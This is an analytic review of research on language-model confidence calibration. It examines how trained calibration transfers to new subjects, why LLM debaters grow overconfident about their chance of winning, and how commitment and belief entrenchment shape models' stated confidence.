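Trained calibration carries over only partly to new subjects. The table shows accuracy and ECE on subjects or datasets outside the training data. The last two columns compare how much of the original ECE each method removed on this new material with how much it removed on the kind of question used in training.

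| Method | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar | ECE removed, unfamiliar | ECE removed, familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR on HotpotQA | 53.3% → 56.2% | 0.40 → 0.21 | 48% | 94% |
| RLCR on mathematics | 47.8% → 50.9% | 0.45 → 0.25 | 44% | 74% |
| ConfTuner, Llama 3.1 8B | 65.6% → 63.6% | 0.226 → 0.125 | 45% | 92% |
| ConfTuner, Qwen2.5 7B | 63.7% → 63.0% | 0.315 → 0.254 | 19% | 33% |
| ConfTuner, Ministral 8B | 59.5% → 59.1% | 0.380 → 0.210 | 45% | 85% |
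| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 45.4% → 45.7% | 0.469 → 0.182 | 61% | 75% |
| Fine-tuning on answer letters | 68.1% → 72.8% | 0.118 → 0.042 | 65% | 74% |

The methods for stated confidence typically removed about half of the error on unfamiliar questions. The letter-based method of Xiao and colleagues transferred best, but its unfamiliar set, ARC-Challenge, also consists of multiple-choice questions, which makes it an easier test. In the experiments of Damani and colleagues, training on HotpotQA with the ordinary reward raised the ECE on unfamiliar questions from 0.40 to 0.46. Even with RLCR, the model could give high confidence to several incompatible answers.

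Calibration also depends on the training questions. Li and colleagues found that training Llama on GSM8K's mathematics problems instead of HotpotQA lowered its ECE on GSM8K from 0.128 to 0.075 but raised it on HotpotQA from 0.041 to 0.231. Both versions were better calibrated on average than the untrained model.

There is less evidence on whether training transfers to new formats. Li and colleagues trained models to state confidence as numbers and then asked them for "low", "medium" or "high". Training raised the average AUROC from 0.52–0.57 to 0.63–0.66, so the improved ranking carried over to words. When Llama expressed its doubts in free text and GPT-4o converted them to percentages, training lowered the average ECE from 0.191 to 0.148. Wang and colleagues also found gains with words and with a scale from 0 to 9, but they trained separately for each format, so they did not test transfer.

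A trained model can also judge another model's answers. Li and colleagues trained Llama to rate answers from GPT-4o, and its ratings had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own confidence. This can correct a closed model's confidence, although it requires running a second model.

All of these tests used questions with an answer key, so trained calibration, like a calibration map, may not carry over to a debater's estimate of its chance of winning.

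It is unclear whether developers use calibration rewards to train released models. Damani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning used rewards for correctness alone, but companies may have changed their methods since. Apart from GPT-3, the models trained in these experiments were small open ones with at most about 8 billion parameters. Good calibration in a commercial model would not be enough to show that its developer used such a reward, because higher accuracy or longer reasoning could also improve calibration.

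## The debate experiment and its starting point

Researchers have mostly measured models' confidence in answers that could be checked against an answer key. Prasad and Nguyen instead asked models how likely they were to win a debate, and repeated the question after every speech. In debates between different models, average confidence rose from 72.9% after the first speech to 83.3% after the last. The models were already far too confident after the first speech, before either side had read anything from the other, so the exchange of arguments could explain the later increase but not the initial overconfidence.

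### How the debates worked

Ten language models available in spring 2025 debated six policy motions. The proposition defended the motion and the opposition argued against it. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and wrote its opening without seeing the other's. After each speech, the debater wrote down its chance of winning as a number from 0 to 100. Prasad and Nguyen call this number a bet.

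The experiment had four arms of 60 debates each. In the first, different models debated each other. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself. One of these three had no other changes. In another, the debaters were told their chance of winning was exactly 50%. In the remaining one, bets were public, while in all the other arms they were private.

When models debated a copy of themselves, their average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the debaters were told their chance of winning was 50%, it rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. The paper's summary of all four arms misprints the average first bet. An appendix gives the correct value, 62.6%, which implies that the arm with public bets started at about 63.5%.

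A bet may not mean quite the same as a stated probability. One appendix describes linear payoffs for the bets, and a linear payoff is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a debater stakes an amount $b$, which it gains if it wins and loses if it loses. With a chance $p$ of winning, it expects

$$pb - (1-p)b = (2p-1)\,b.$$

The best stake is then 100 for any chance above 50%, even 51%, and 0 for any chance below it. Most of the debaters don't seem to have reasoned this way, since their average bets were well below 100. Those told that their chance was 50% bet 50.0 on average, as they would if they treated their bets as probabilities. But another appendix discusses strategic bets, so some of the numbers may not be honest estimates.

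### Why the bets show overconfidence without a judge

Exactly one side wins each debate, so average confidence should be 50% no matter who judges. Overconfidence is therefore the average bet minus 50, which is 33.3 points for the final bets in debates between different models. Expected calibration error can never be smaller than overconfidence, so it must be at least 0.333 for these bets.

Both sides' closing bets were above 75% in 61.7% of the debates between different models, and in 32.5% of all 240 debates. The paper's text also gives 61.7% as the share in which both closing bets were above 50%, but its breakdown of the bets adds up to 87.5%.

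Prasad and Nguyen call it a logical impossibility for both sides to be so confident. This is true of two debaters with the same information, but debaters who know different things can both put their chance of winning above 50% without either making a mistake. Suppose each speech is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong speech beats a weak one 90% of the time, and two equally good speeches each win half the time. A debater that knows only the quality of its own speech has a 70% chance of winning if that speech is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak. Both debaters state 70% in the quarter of debates where both speeches are strong, and both state 30% in the quarter where both are weak. Every debater is calibrated, and the average stated confidence across all debates is 50%.

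There is a limit to how often this can happen. Let $f$ be the share of debates in which both sides bet above 75%, and $g$ the share in which exactly one side does. The number of such bets per debate is $2f + g$, and at most $f + g$ of them can win. If the bets are calibrated, more than three quarters of them should win, so

$$f + g > \tfrac{3}{4}(2f + g), \quad \text{which gives} \quad g > 2f.$$

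The two shares can't add up to more than 1, so $f$ must be below one third. The observed share of 61.7% is almost twice that limit. Even if every debater that bet above 75% against a less confident opponent had won, only about 62% of the bets above 75% would have been right. By the last round, the two debaters had read mostly the same speeches, so they had little private information to justify such different views.

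The 50% standard applies only to the average. The opposition won 71.7% of the time, so 50% was not the best forecast for each debater. A forecaster that knew only this rate would give the opposition a 71.7% chance and the proposition 28.3%. Its expected Brier score would be 0.203, compared with 0.250 for a forecaster that always stated 50%. If every debater had stated the average last bet of 83.3%, the score would have been 0.361, and opposition debaters would have been overconfident by about 12 points and proposition debaters by 55.

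The advantage of one side can't excuse the high average, because whatever it adds to the opposition's chance it takes from the proposition's.

### How much was there before the exchange

The excess of the last bet over 50% has two parts. If $c_1$ is the average first bet and $c_3$ the average last bet,

$$c_3 - 50 = (c_1 - 50) + (c_3 - c_1).$$

The first part is the excess in baseline confidence, which the debaters reported before seeing any of the opponent's text. The second is escalation, the rise in confidence during the exchange. The table shows both in percentage points for the three arms with private bets.

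| Arm | Excess at the first bet | Escalation | Excess at the last bet | Share present at the first bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 22.9 | 10.4 | 33.3 | 69% |
| Copies | 14.1 | 11.1 | 25.2 | 56% |
| Copies told their chance was 50% | 0.0 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0% |

In debates between different models, more than two thirds of the final bet's excess over 50% was there before any opposing speech. Attributing the whole excess to the debate would therefore overstate the rise in confidence by a factor of more than three. In debates against a copy of the same model, the factor would be smaller but still more than two.

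The first two arms differed more in starting confidence than in how much confidence rose. Debaters facing a copy of themselves began 8.8 points lower than those facing another model. Neither group had read an opposing speech yet, so the opponent's arguments can't explain this difference. The difference may come from what the prompt told the models about their opponent.

The high first bets are overplacement, which is a different error from overconfidence about factual questions, so results on factual questions don't predict the 72.9%.

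The 22.9-point excess is a "baseline" only in the sense that it was measured before the opponent's first contribution. Each debater placed its first bet after writing its opening speech, so the bet may already reflect the effect of having argued for one side.

### Why an average rise is an error

A debater should change its estimate when it reads a good argument. What it shouldn't be able to do is predict the direction of the change. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use this principle to test how models revise their beliefs. If $b$ is a reasoner's current probability and $\Delta b$ the next change in it, then for a reasoner that follows the rules of probability

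$$E[\Delta b \mid b = p] = 0 \quad \text{for every } p.$$

If a debater expects to be 83% confident after the next two rounds, it should state 83% now. It might learn that its case is stronger or weaker than it thought, but these possibilities should balance.

The reason is even simpler in a debate, where anything that improves one side's chance of winning reduces the other's by the same amount. If an argument raises the proposition's chance from 50% to 60%, it lowers the opposition's from 50% to 40%. So when two calibrated debaters have the same information, the changes in their confidence add up to zero in every debate. If they have different information, the changes may not cancel out in each debate, but the debaters' average confidence over many debates still stays at 50%.

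The models in the first arm didn't start at 50%, so they were not calibrated at the outset. That makes a rise in confidence harder to justify, because evidence should on average lower an overconfident debater's confidence. Suppose a debater starts at 72.9% when its true chance is 50%, and then receives a signal that points to the eventual winner 80% of the time. A favorable signal multiplies its odds by four, raising its confidence to 91.5%, and an unfavorable signal divides its odds by four, lowering its confidence to 40.2%. The two signals are equally likely, so a debater that updates correctly falls to 65.9% on average, which is closer to its true chance.

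Any increase in average confidence from a starting point of 50% or above is therefore an error. Only debaters that began below 50% on average could improve by becoming more confident. The starting level therefore doesn't explain the 10.4-point rise. The experiment shows that confidence rose over time, but not that the opponent caused the rise.

### What could have raised the bets

By the last bet, the debater had read an opponent's speeches, written two more of its own, spent longer as an advocate and already answered the same question about its chances twice. Any of these could have raised its confidence.

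The word "debate" suggests that the opponent's text caused the rise in confidence. A weak rebuttal may convince a debater that it is winning, or a model may notice flaws in an opposing speech more readily than flaws in its own. The opponent's text could also have lowered confidence and so limited the overconfidence, even though the average rose. For example, if a debater's own speeches raised its confidence by 15 points and the opponent's arguments lowered it by 5, the net rise would be 10.

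The debater's own speeches are a strong alternative explanation. The ownership experiments showed that models are more confident in an answer that appears in their own turn, and by the last bet a debater has three of its own speeches in its context, all arguing for the same conclusion.

He and colleagues found that models reasoning without an opponent also revise their beliefs in a predictable direction. They had a separate model rate how strongly each piece of reasoning supported a claim, and then fitted a line to the changes:

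$$\Delta b = \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \varepsilon.$$

A positive slope $\beta_1$ means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a slope of 0.1, the average change in belief per step is 6 percentage points higher for a model that starts at 80% than for one that starts at 20%.

They tested six models with three prompts on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 setups in which the model reasoned alone, and significantly so in 48. When two copies of a model argued opposite positions, the slope was positive in 41 of 54 and significant in 15.

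The comparison between debate and reasoning alone is mixed. On the forecasts, 15 of the 18 setups with one model had a significant positive slope, but none of the 18 debates did. On the paper decisions, the average slope was 0.14 in the debates and 0.06 in reasoning alone. A step in a debate isn't the same as a step in a chain of thought, so the slopes are not directly comparable in size. Still, the results show that a model can make this kind of error without an opponent.

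They also can't fully explain the rising bets. A slope describes how changes differ between high and low beliefs, while Prasad and Nguyen report an average change. If one belief rises from 80% to 90% and another falls from 20% to 10%, the slope is positive but the average stays at 50%. Bets that start well above 50% could rise through entrenchment. But a debater that starts at 50% has no leaning to strengthen, and the debaters told that their chance was 50% still raised their bets by 7.1 points.

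Repeated asking is the least promising explanation on current evidence. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated their confidence over five turns without an opponent. Average confidence fell by 3.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and barely changed for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But on factual and technical questions, it was already close to 100%, so it had little room to rise.

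*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) compared useful hints with placebo hints that carried no information. In an open-ended guessing game, placebo hints raised P(True) by 5.6 points on average, while useful hints raised it by 14.1. In the same game, placebo hints hardly changed the stated confidence of Llama 3.1 70B. A longer conversation can therefore raise some measures of confidence on its own, but there is little sign that it raises stated confidence, which is what the debaters reported.

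### The advocate's role, in people and in models

A debater's task is to win, and that role may itself raise the debater's confidence, though the evidence for this comes from human debaters. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, where the organizers assigned sides at random. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, then filled in one survey just before the debate and another after about an hour of speeches.

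One question asked debaters for the probability that the proposition would win most of the other debates on the same motion. It excluded their own debate so that the answer would reflect the strength of the case rather than their skill. Under a quadratic scoring rule, more accurate answers improved their chance of a cash prize. Before anyone had spoken, debaters assigned to the proposition put this probability 5.9 percentage points higher than those assigned to the opposition did. Because sides were assigned at random, the assignment and the preparation must have caused the gap.

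The debate itself added little to the gap. In the two online competitions, which repeated the question afterwards, the gap grew by 1.1 points, with a standard error of 1.2. On average, debaters could name 2.8 arguments for the other side before the debate and 3.5 afterwards, so they had not simply ignored it. A prize ten times as large reduced the gap by 4.1 points, but this reduction was not statistically significant either.

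Both debaters' bets can be expressed as the proposition's chance of winning. If each debater gives its own side a 64.1% chance, the opposition debater gives the proposition only 35.9%, so their estimates differ by 28.2 points. For copies of the same model, this gap grew by 22.2 points to 50.4 by the last bet.

| Gap between the two sides (points) | Before reading or hearing the other side | Increase by the end |
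|---|---|---|
| Human debaters | 5.9 | 1.1 |
| Copies of the same model | 28.2 | 22.2 |

The comparison is rough because the models bet on their own debate and had already written a speech when they placed their first bet. The human question excluded any belief that one's own speeches had gone well, and such a belief could be a large part of what raised the models' bets. Still, the human results suggest how the role alone might affect confidence. The effect appeared as soon as people had prepared a side, and it persisted through the debate without clearly growing. If the role affects models similarly, it would help explain their high first bet more than it would help explain the later rise.

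Overconfidence may also help an advocate. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters scored higher when their beliefs happened to favor the side they had to argue. A model that has learned from human debates might imitate a confident advocate without estimating its chances, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Prasad and Nguyen make a more direct comparison with American college debaters, whose average confidence they give as 65%, with a standard deviation of 35.1 points. The data come from Meer and Van Wesep's *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance* (2007), which compared university debaters' predictions with the results of their debates. More experienced debaters predicted more accurately but were still overconfident.

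The human average is 7.9 points below the average first bet in debates between different models and almost equal to the average first bet in debates between copies of the same model. The human forecasts vary so widely that it would take about 80 of them to bring the standard error down to half of the 7.9-point difference. The averages alone are therefore weak evidence that models are worse than people.

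The spread of the college debaters' forecasts shows that some of them expected to lose. If none had forecast below 50%, a group averaging 65% could have had a standard deviation of at most about 23 points, and theirs was larger. Among the models, both sides finished above 50% in 87.5% of all debates, so at most one debate in eight had a debater that doubted it would win. People in this comparison were overconfident on average but could recognize some of their likely defeats, which the models rarely did.

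### Debaters told that their chance was 50%

The third arm seems to solve the problem of the high baseline. Prasad and Nguyen told the debaters that their chance of winning was 50%. Average confidence started at 50.0% but still rose by 7.1 points. If the instruction removed the initial overconfidence, something that happened later must have caused the rise.

But a debater can repeat a number from the prompt without adopting it as its own estimate. An average of exactly 50.0% suggests that the models mostly repeated the number. They may still have tended to favor their own side, and this may have affected their estimates again once the debate gave them something else to base a number on. Part of the 7.1 points would then be baseline overconfidence that the instruction had hidden for one round.

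The prompt printed in the paper's appendix for the arm with public bets also states that the chance is 50%, yet the first bets in that arm averaged about 63.5%, which gives some reason for suspicion. If the debaters really received that prompt, the same information determined the first bet when bets were private but had almost no effect when they were public. The appendix may instead print the wrong prompt, in which case comparing the two arms doesn't show how strongly the instruction affects bets.

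Confidence rose less after the first bet among debaters who received the instruction than among the copies who did not, so the gap between the two groups grew from 14.1 points at the first bet to 18.1 at the last. The instruction must therefore have done more than hold down the first bet. If it had simply worn off, the gap should have narrowed. In a version of the experiment with four rounds, confidence started at 49.7% and ended at 58.6%, so an additional round still didn't bring it near the 75.2% of the ordinary copies.

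Comparing the rises in percentage points may mislead, since the same number of points means more near the top of the scale. A rise from 50% to 60% cuts the chance of losing by a fifth, while a rise from 85% to 95% cuts it by two thirds. Log-odds allow for this. They are also the scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up, so the same evidence should produce the same change from any starting point. The change is

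$$\Delta L = \ln\frac{c_3}{1-c_3} - \ln\frac{c_1}{1-c_1}.$$

| Arm | Log-odds at the first bet | Log-odds at the last bet | Rise in log-odds | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 0.99 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 10.4 |
| Copies | 0.58 | 1.11 | 0.53 | 11.1 |
| Copies told their chance was 50% | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 7.1 |

On this scale, confidence rose most in debates between different models, while in percentage points it rose most in debates between copies of the same model. Debaters told that their chance of winning was 50% had a rise a little over half as large as that of the ordinary copies. If debating had the same effect on both groups, the debaters told 50% would have risen from 50% to about 63%, but they reached only 57.1%.

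These values use the log-odds of each arm's average bet. Averaging the individual log-odds instead could give different values, especially if some debaters bet close to 100, so small differences between the arms may not be meaningful. The difference between 0.29 and 0.53 is large enough to be interesting.

One explanation is that a debater that already thinks it is ahead may be more inclined to read the next exchange as confirmation than one that starts level. Across the three arms, a higher start did go with a larger rise in log-odds. Another explanation is that the debaters kept the 50% in mind and limited their later bets because of it. Both would produce a smaller rise, and the arms also differ in their opponents and prompts, so three averages aren't enough to tell which is right.

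The 7.1-point rise is therefore good evidence that confidence increases during debate even when the initial confidence is right on average, but it doesn't cleanly measure how much debate would raise the confidence of a model that wasn't overconfident to begin with. That increase could be smaller, if part of the rise was the return of overconfidence that the instruction had suppressed, or larger, if the instruction also restrained the later bets.

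### Prompt remedies and the missing arm

Prasad and Nguyen also tried to reduce the escalation with other prompts. One asked debaters to think about why they would win and to explicitly consider why their opponent could win. Confidence still rose, but less than in the main arms. This prompt resembles the one that told a reviewing agent to search for bugs.

Such a prompt can help without showing what causes the overconfidence. Thinking about the opponent's case might correct a one-sided reading of the opposing speeches, or it might offset the debater's own three one-sided speeches. The prompt might also just signal that the user wants a lower number. Anyone relying on the bets in an application would have to check whether debaters that go on to lose become less confident than those that go on to win.

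Reducing escalation also leaves most of the error in the first arm uncorrected. If confidence did not rise at all in debates between different models, the last bet would still be 72.9%, which is 22.9 points too high. Telling the debaters that their chance of winning is 50% had a larger effect, but this only works when a user knows the right average in advance.

Every experiment in the appendices includes an opponent. The experiments change the prompt, the number of rounds or who can see the bets, but between the first and last bet every debater reads opposing speeches and writes more of its own. Comparing the arms can show that these changes matter, but not how much confidence would have risen if the opponent had given no speeches.

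Testing this would require a model to write the same three speeches for one side and place the same three bets without receiving any text from an opponent. Its own speeches, its role and the repeated question would remain. If its confidence still rose by about 10 points, the opponent's text would have added little on balance. If its confidence stayed flat, the exchange would be the likely cause of the rise in the debates. If it rose by more than 10 points, the opponent's text would have kept the debaters' confidence lower.

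## Experiments that separate debate from its starting point

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) includes the kind of control that Prasad and Nguyen's experiment lacks, but for a different kind of debate. Copies of a model discussed a question with a known answer and could change their answers. Average confidence ended almost the same whether or not the copies read each other's arguments, but it was already so close to 100% that it had little room to rise.

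### Debate, self-revision and irrelevant text

Each team had ten copies of one model. Every copy answered the question, explained its answer briefly and stated its confidence from 0 to 100, then revised its reply twice. In the debate condition, each copy received its own previous answer along with the answers, explanations and confidences of the other nine. In the self-revision condition, it received the same request and its own previous answer, but nothing from the others. In a third condition, it received explanations that copies had written for unrelated problems, to test whether extra text has an effect regardless of its topic.

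The questions came from GSM-Hard, which puts unusually large numbers into grade-school math problems, and from difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics and formal logic. The table gives the averages, in percent, for single copies after the last round.

| Model and test | Confidence, debate | Confidence, self-revision | Confidence, irrelevant text | Accuracy, debate | Accuracy, self-revision | Accuracy, irrelevant text |
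|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM-Hard | 97.9 | 97.7 | 98.3 | 56.1 | 54.0 | 55.1 |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 98.1 | 97.9 | 98.8 | 14.4 | 37.3 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 89.3 | 88.1 | 90.2 | 36.9 | 32.2 | 26.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 95.1 | 93.5 | 94.8 | 59.9 | 62.2 | 61.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU | 98.9 | 98.2 | 99.3 | 59.0 | 63.5 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 84.7 | 85.9 | 85.5 | 43.8 | 42.4 | 39.8 |

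Final confidence under debate differed from self-revision by between −1.2 and +1.6 points. The two conditions appear to share their first round, since their published first-round results are identical. If so, the starting confidence $c_1$ cancels out, and the difference in final confidence equals the difference in how much confidence rose:

$$(c_3^{\text{debate}} - c_1) - (c_3^{\text{self}} - c_1) = c_3^{\text{debate}} - c_3^{\text{self}}.$$

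Even the small differences probably have little to do with what the other copies argued. Compared with self-revision, debate raised confidence in five of the six combinations, by 0.2 to 1.6 points, but irrelevant text also raised it in five, by 0.6 to 2.1 points.

The copies influenced each other's answers during debate, but the exchange did not make them much more confident. On the MMLU questions, an average of 90.1% of the Qwen copies ended on the same answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after self-revision.

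The result is weaker than it looks because most of the stated confidences started at the maximum. Before any exchange, between 78.5% and 95.6% of them were exactly 100, depending on the model, and a copy that starts at 100 cannot become more confident. Llama provides the best test. Its opening confidence averaged about 90, so the fifth of its answers below 100 must have averaged only about 50. After self-revision, its confidence could still rise by 12 points on GSM-Hard and 14 points on MMLU. Debate raised it by 1.2 points on GSM-Hard and lowered it by 1.2 points on MMLU. That is evidence against a large effect of other copies' arguments, but it comes from one small model and 100 questions per test.

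In one of the six combinations, Ministral on GSM-Hard, debate led to much more overconfidence than self-revision did (83.7 points versus 60.6). Of this 23.1-point difference, 22.9 points came from lower accuracy and only 0.2 from higher confidence, a split that the overconfidence scores alone don't show. Copies of Ministral that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others, and the model was just as confident at the end. In the other five combinations, average overconfidence was 42.0 points after debate and 41.8 after self-revision.

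Bertalanič and Fortuna also compared the average confidence of right and wrong copies. Across the six combinations, right copies were 4.7 points more confident than wrong ones after self-revision but only 2.5 points more confident after debate, and the gap shrank in every combination. They attribute this to conformity, which would raise confidence in right and wrong answers alike. But irrelevant text, which contained no answers to the question to conform to, also reduced the average gap to 2.5 points. A longer and more distracting prompt is therefore enough to explain most of the shrinkage.

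### The effect of a model's own commitment

In self-revision, a model still sees its previous answer, so the method can't measure how much seeing that answer contributes to the model's confidence. Kumaran and colleagues measured this by hiding the first answer. This is possible with a model because a researcher can delete its answer from the conversation, whereas people can't forget their own choice on request.

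Gemma 3 12B first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt either showed the model its answer or replaced it with "xx". The prompt also included advice attributed to another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. The adviser did not exist, so the researchers could test every combination on the same 2,000 questions.

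Across all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and there was no advice, the model never changed its answer. Under opposing advice, it changed its answer in 85.0% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 39.2% when it was visible.

The researchers also compared the model's final confidence in its first choice with that of an ideal observer who applies Bayes' rule. They computed confidence from token probabilities after temperature scaling. Suppose the model is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other one. The correct new confidence is

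$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = 0.63.$$

The table shows how far the model's confidence was above or below the ideal observer's, in percentage points.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 21.0 |
| Agrees | 5.1 | 9.0 |
| Opposes | −30.0 | 8.6 |

The top row isolates the effect of commitment. The model has learned nothing new, yet seeing its own answer makes it 21 points too confident. The bottom row adds opposition. With its own answer hidden, the model changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule. In the example above, a change that large would take it from 80% to about 37%, so it would switch sides. It responded too strongly even to an adviser with 50% accuracy, which is chance on a two-option question. When such an adviser disagreed, the model usually switched if its initial confidence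 was below 77%, although it would have made some of these switches without any advice.

When the first answer is visible, the model gives too much weight both to its own answer and to the critic. These two large errors mostly cancel out, leaving the model only 8.6 points too confident.

The commitment effect depends on whose answer it is. When Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible answer came from a different model, it changed the answer 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%). This fits the ownership bias that appears when an answer is moved between turns. On a trivial task, choosing which of two numbers is even, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's answer with the wrong one. The model then changed the answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real answer, so it was not just copying what it saw.

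### Why opposition doesn't lower a debater's bet

Opposing advice strongly lowered Gemma's confidence in its first choice, but the debaters' bets rose as they read opposing speeches. Results differ between studies partly because the studies measure confidence in different answers. Kumaran and colleagues track confidence in the first choice even after the model abandons it, whereas Bertalanič and Fortuna record confidence in whatever answer the model currently gives.

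In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025), for example, two models discuss a question and exchange confidence scores. Asked about ancient crops in China, GPT-4o mini first gave a wrong answer with 71% confidence. It then read Llama 3.1 70B's argument for another answer, given with 85% confidence, and switched to that answer with 73% confidence. Its confidence in its current answer rose by 2 points, but its confidence in its first answer must have fallen from 71% to 27% or less.

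This explains how opposition can lead models to change their answers in one experiment and leave average confidence almost flat in another. But it makes the rising bets more puzzling. A debater can't switch from its assigned side, so its bets always refer to the same side, just as the confidence that Kumaran and colleagues track always refers to the same answer. If opposing speeches had the same effect as opposing advice, the bets should have fallen.

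One reason the debaters didn't lower their confidence may be that disagreement from an assigned opponent carries no information. An adviser who disagrees when they could have agreed gives the model a reason for doubt. A debate opponent argues the side the organisers assigned, however strong the debater's case is. Because this disagreement is equally likely whether the debater's case is strong or weak, under Bayes' rule it should not change the debater's confidence. Only the quality of the opposing arguments should. This would explain why confidence didn't fall, but not why it would rise.

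The amount of the debater's own text may also matter. Showing Gemma its own one-line answer was enough to offset most of the effect of opposing advice. If commitment grows with the length of what a model has written, a debater's three speeches could outweigh the opposition, but the Gemma experiment didn't vary the length.

Confidence was also measured differently. Gemma's came from the token probabilities of two options, while the debaters wrote down a number, and the two measures are only loosely related. To separate these explanations, researchers could give debaters the same critical speech twice, once as the work of an assigned opponent and once as the verdict of a reviewer who was free to agree. If confidence fell only under the second label, that would suggest the assigned role was the cause.

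Assigning sides also seems to make models' answers less accurate. Lin and Hooi tested an older debate method in which one model must oppose the other's answer. In seven of eight comparisons, it was less accurate than ordinary debate without confidence scores. They observed that the opposing model gave wrong answers to questions it could originally answer correctly. The method also uses a moderator to choose the final answer, so the assigned sides may not explain all of the lost accuracy.

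### Belief changes when a model reasons alone

Commitment can raise confidence without an opponent, and so may belief entrenchment, which He and colleagues found in models reasoning alone. They measure entrenchment with the Martingale Score, the slope of belief change on prior belief, which is ideally zero. The table averages the published scores over six models and three prompts.

| Kind of question | Reasoning alone | Two copies debating |
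|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of real events | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Disputed opinions | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Decisions on conference papers | 0.06 | 0.14 |

When He and colleagues pool all the data in one regression, they find that debate reduces entrenchment. The averages for forecasts and opinions also show a reduction, but for papers debate has the higher average entrenchment score, which the single pooled effect does not show.

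The score leaves out the regression's intercept $\beta_0$, on which the average change also depends:

$$\overline{\Delta b} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, \overline{b_{\text{prior}}}.$$

If every debater's confidence rose by 10 points, the slope would be zero and the intercept 0.10, so the debate would have a perfect Martingale Score despite strong escalation.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much entrenchment could add to bets that start high. With a slope of 0.1 and an intercept of −0.05, an average bet of 50% would not change, but the average first bet of 72.9% in debates between different models would rise to 77.7% after two steps. This rise of 4.8 points is a little under half of the observed 10.4. The calculation is only an illustration, because a round of debate is not equivalent to a step of reasoning.

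The estimates came from a separate model, GPT-4o, which read both sides in the debates. The scores therefore describe how an observer's belief changes, not how sure either debater is of winning. Two human raters' estimates correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72. This suggests that GPT-4o's estimates are sensible, but a judge that consistently overreacts can still correlate highly with one that doesn't.

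Errors in the estimates can even create a slope. If the first estimate is too high by chance, the next change will tend to be negative. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the true beliefs and $\sigma_e^2$ that of independent errors in the estimates. If the true beliefs never change, the expected slope is

$$-\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

If the beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the errors 0.1, this is −0.1. The positive scores for models reasoning alone may therefore be too low, and the slightly negative scores in 12 of the 18 forecasting debates are poor evidence that debate corrects a bias. None of those negative scores was statistically significant, either.

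*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* tested more directly whether stated confidence changes as a model elaborates on its own answers. The follow-up prompts requested more detail or reasons, without agreeing or disagreeing with the answers. But the results cover only 15 questions per model, five of each of three kinds. The open-ended questions most resemble debate motions, and on those five, average confidence fell by 9.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and rose by 2.6 points for GPT-5.2.

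The statistics are also inconsistent. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* tests whether Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence changed, and reports the result as t = 0.38 in its abstract and t = 1.47 in its results. It describes Gemini's calibration error during elaboration as flat at about 0.333, but its own values over the five turns are 0.331, 0.199, 0.332, 0.066 and 0.333. In the control condition, the model answered the same question in five separate conversations, and its error reportedly fell from 0.327 to 0.005 after the first. The model had no memory of the earlier conversations, so repetition can't have improved its calibration. Either the scoring must have changed or the data contain a mistake. The study therefore gives no reliable estimate of how much confidence a model gains from rereading its own answers.

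### Calibrating the agents before they talk

If debaters start out too confident, one could calibrate them first and see whether their confidence still rises. Lin and Hooi did something close to this. GPT-4o mini debated either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft, on four sets of questions. Each model gave an answer and a confidence, then the two took turns replying for two more rounds. Lin and Hooi fitted calibration maps to opening answers on separate questions and applied them to the confidence in every round.

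The table shows the ECE of stated confidence with and without Platt scaling, averaged over the eight combinations of partner and question set. The values before debate are averages over the two partners.

| | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.294 | 0.232 |
| Platt scaling | 0.045 | 0.095 |

Without calibration, the error fell after debate. With Platt scaling, it roughly doubled after debate but was still much lower than without calibration. This increase does not necessarily mean that debate brought back some of the overconfidence that calibration had removed.

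The increase has more ordinary explanations. The researchers measured the error before debate on the same questions they used to fit the maps, which makes it look too small. The error after debate covers only the final answer, which the system takes from the more confident model, and choosing the higher of two imperfect confidence estimates tends to select one that is too high. The increase could also reflect underconfidence, since ECE doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low. In all eight combinations, the debate with Platt scaling was more accurate than the average of the two models working alone, so a map fitted to opening answers would make the final confidences too low.

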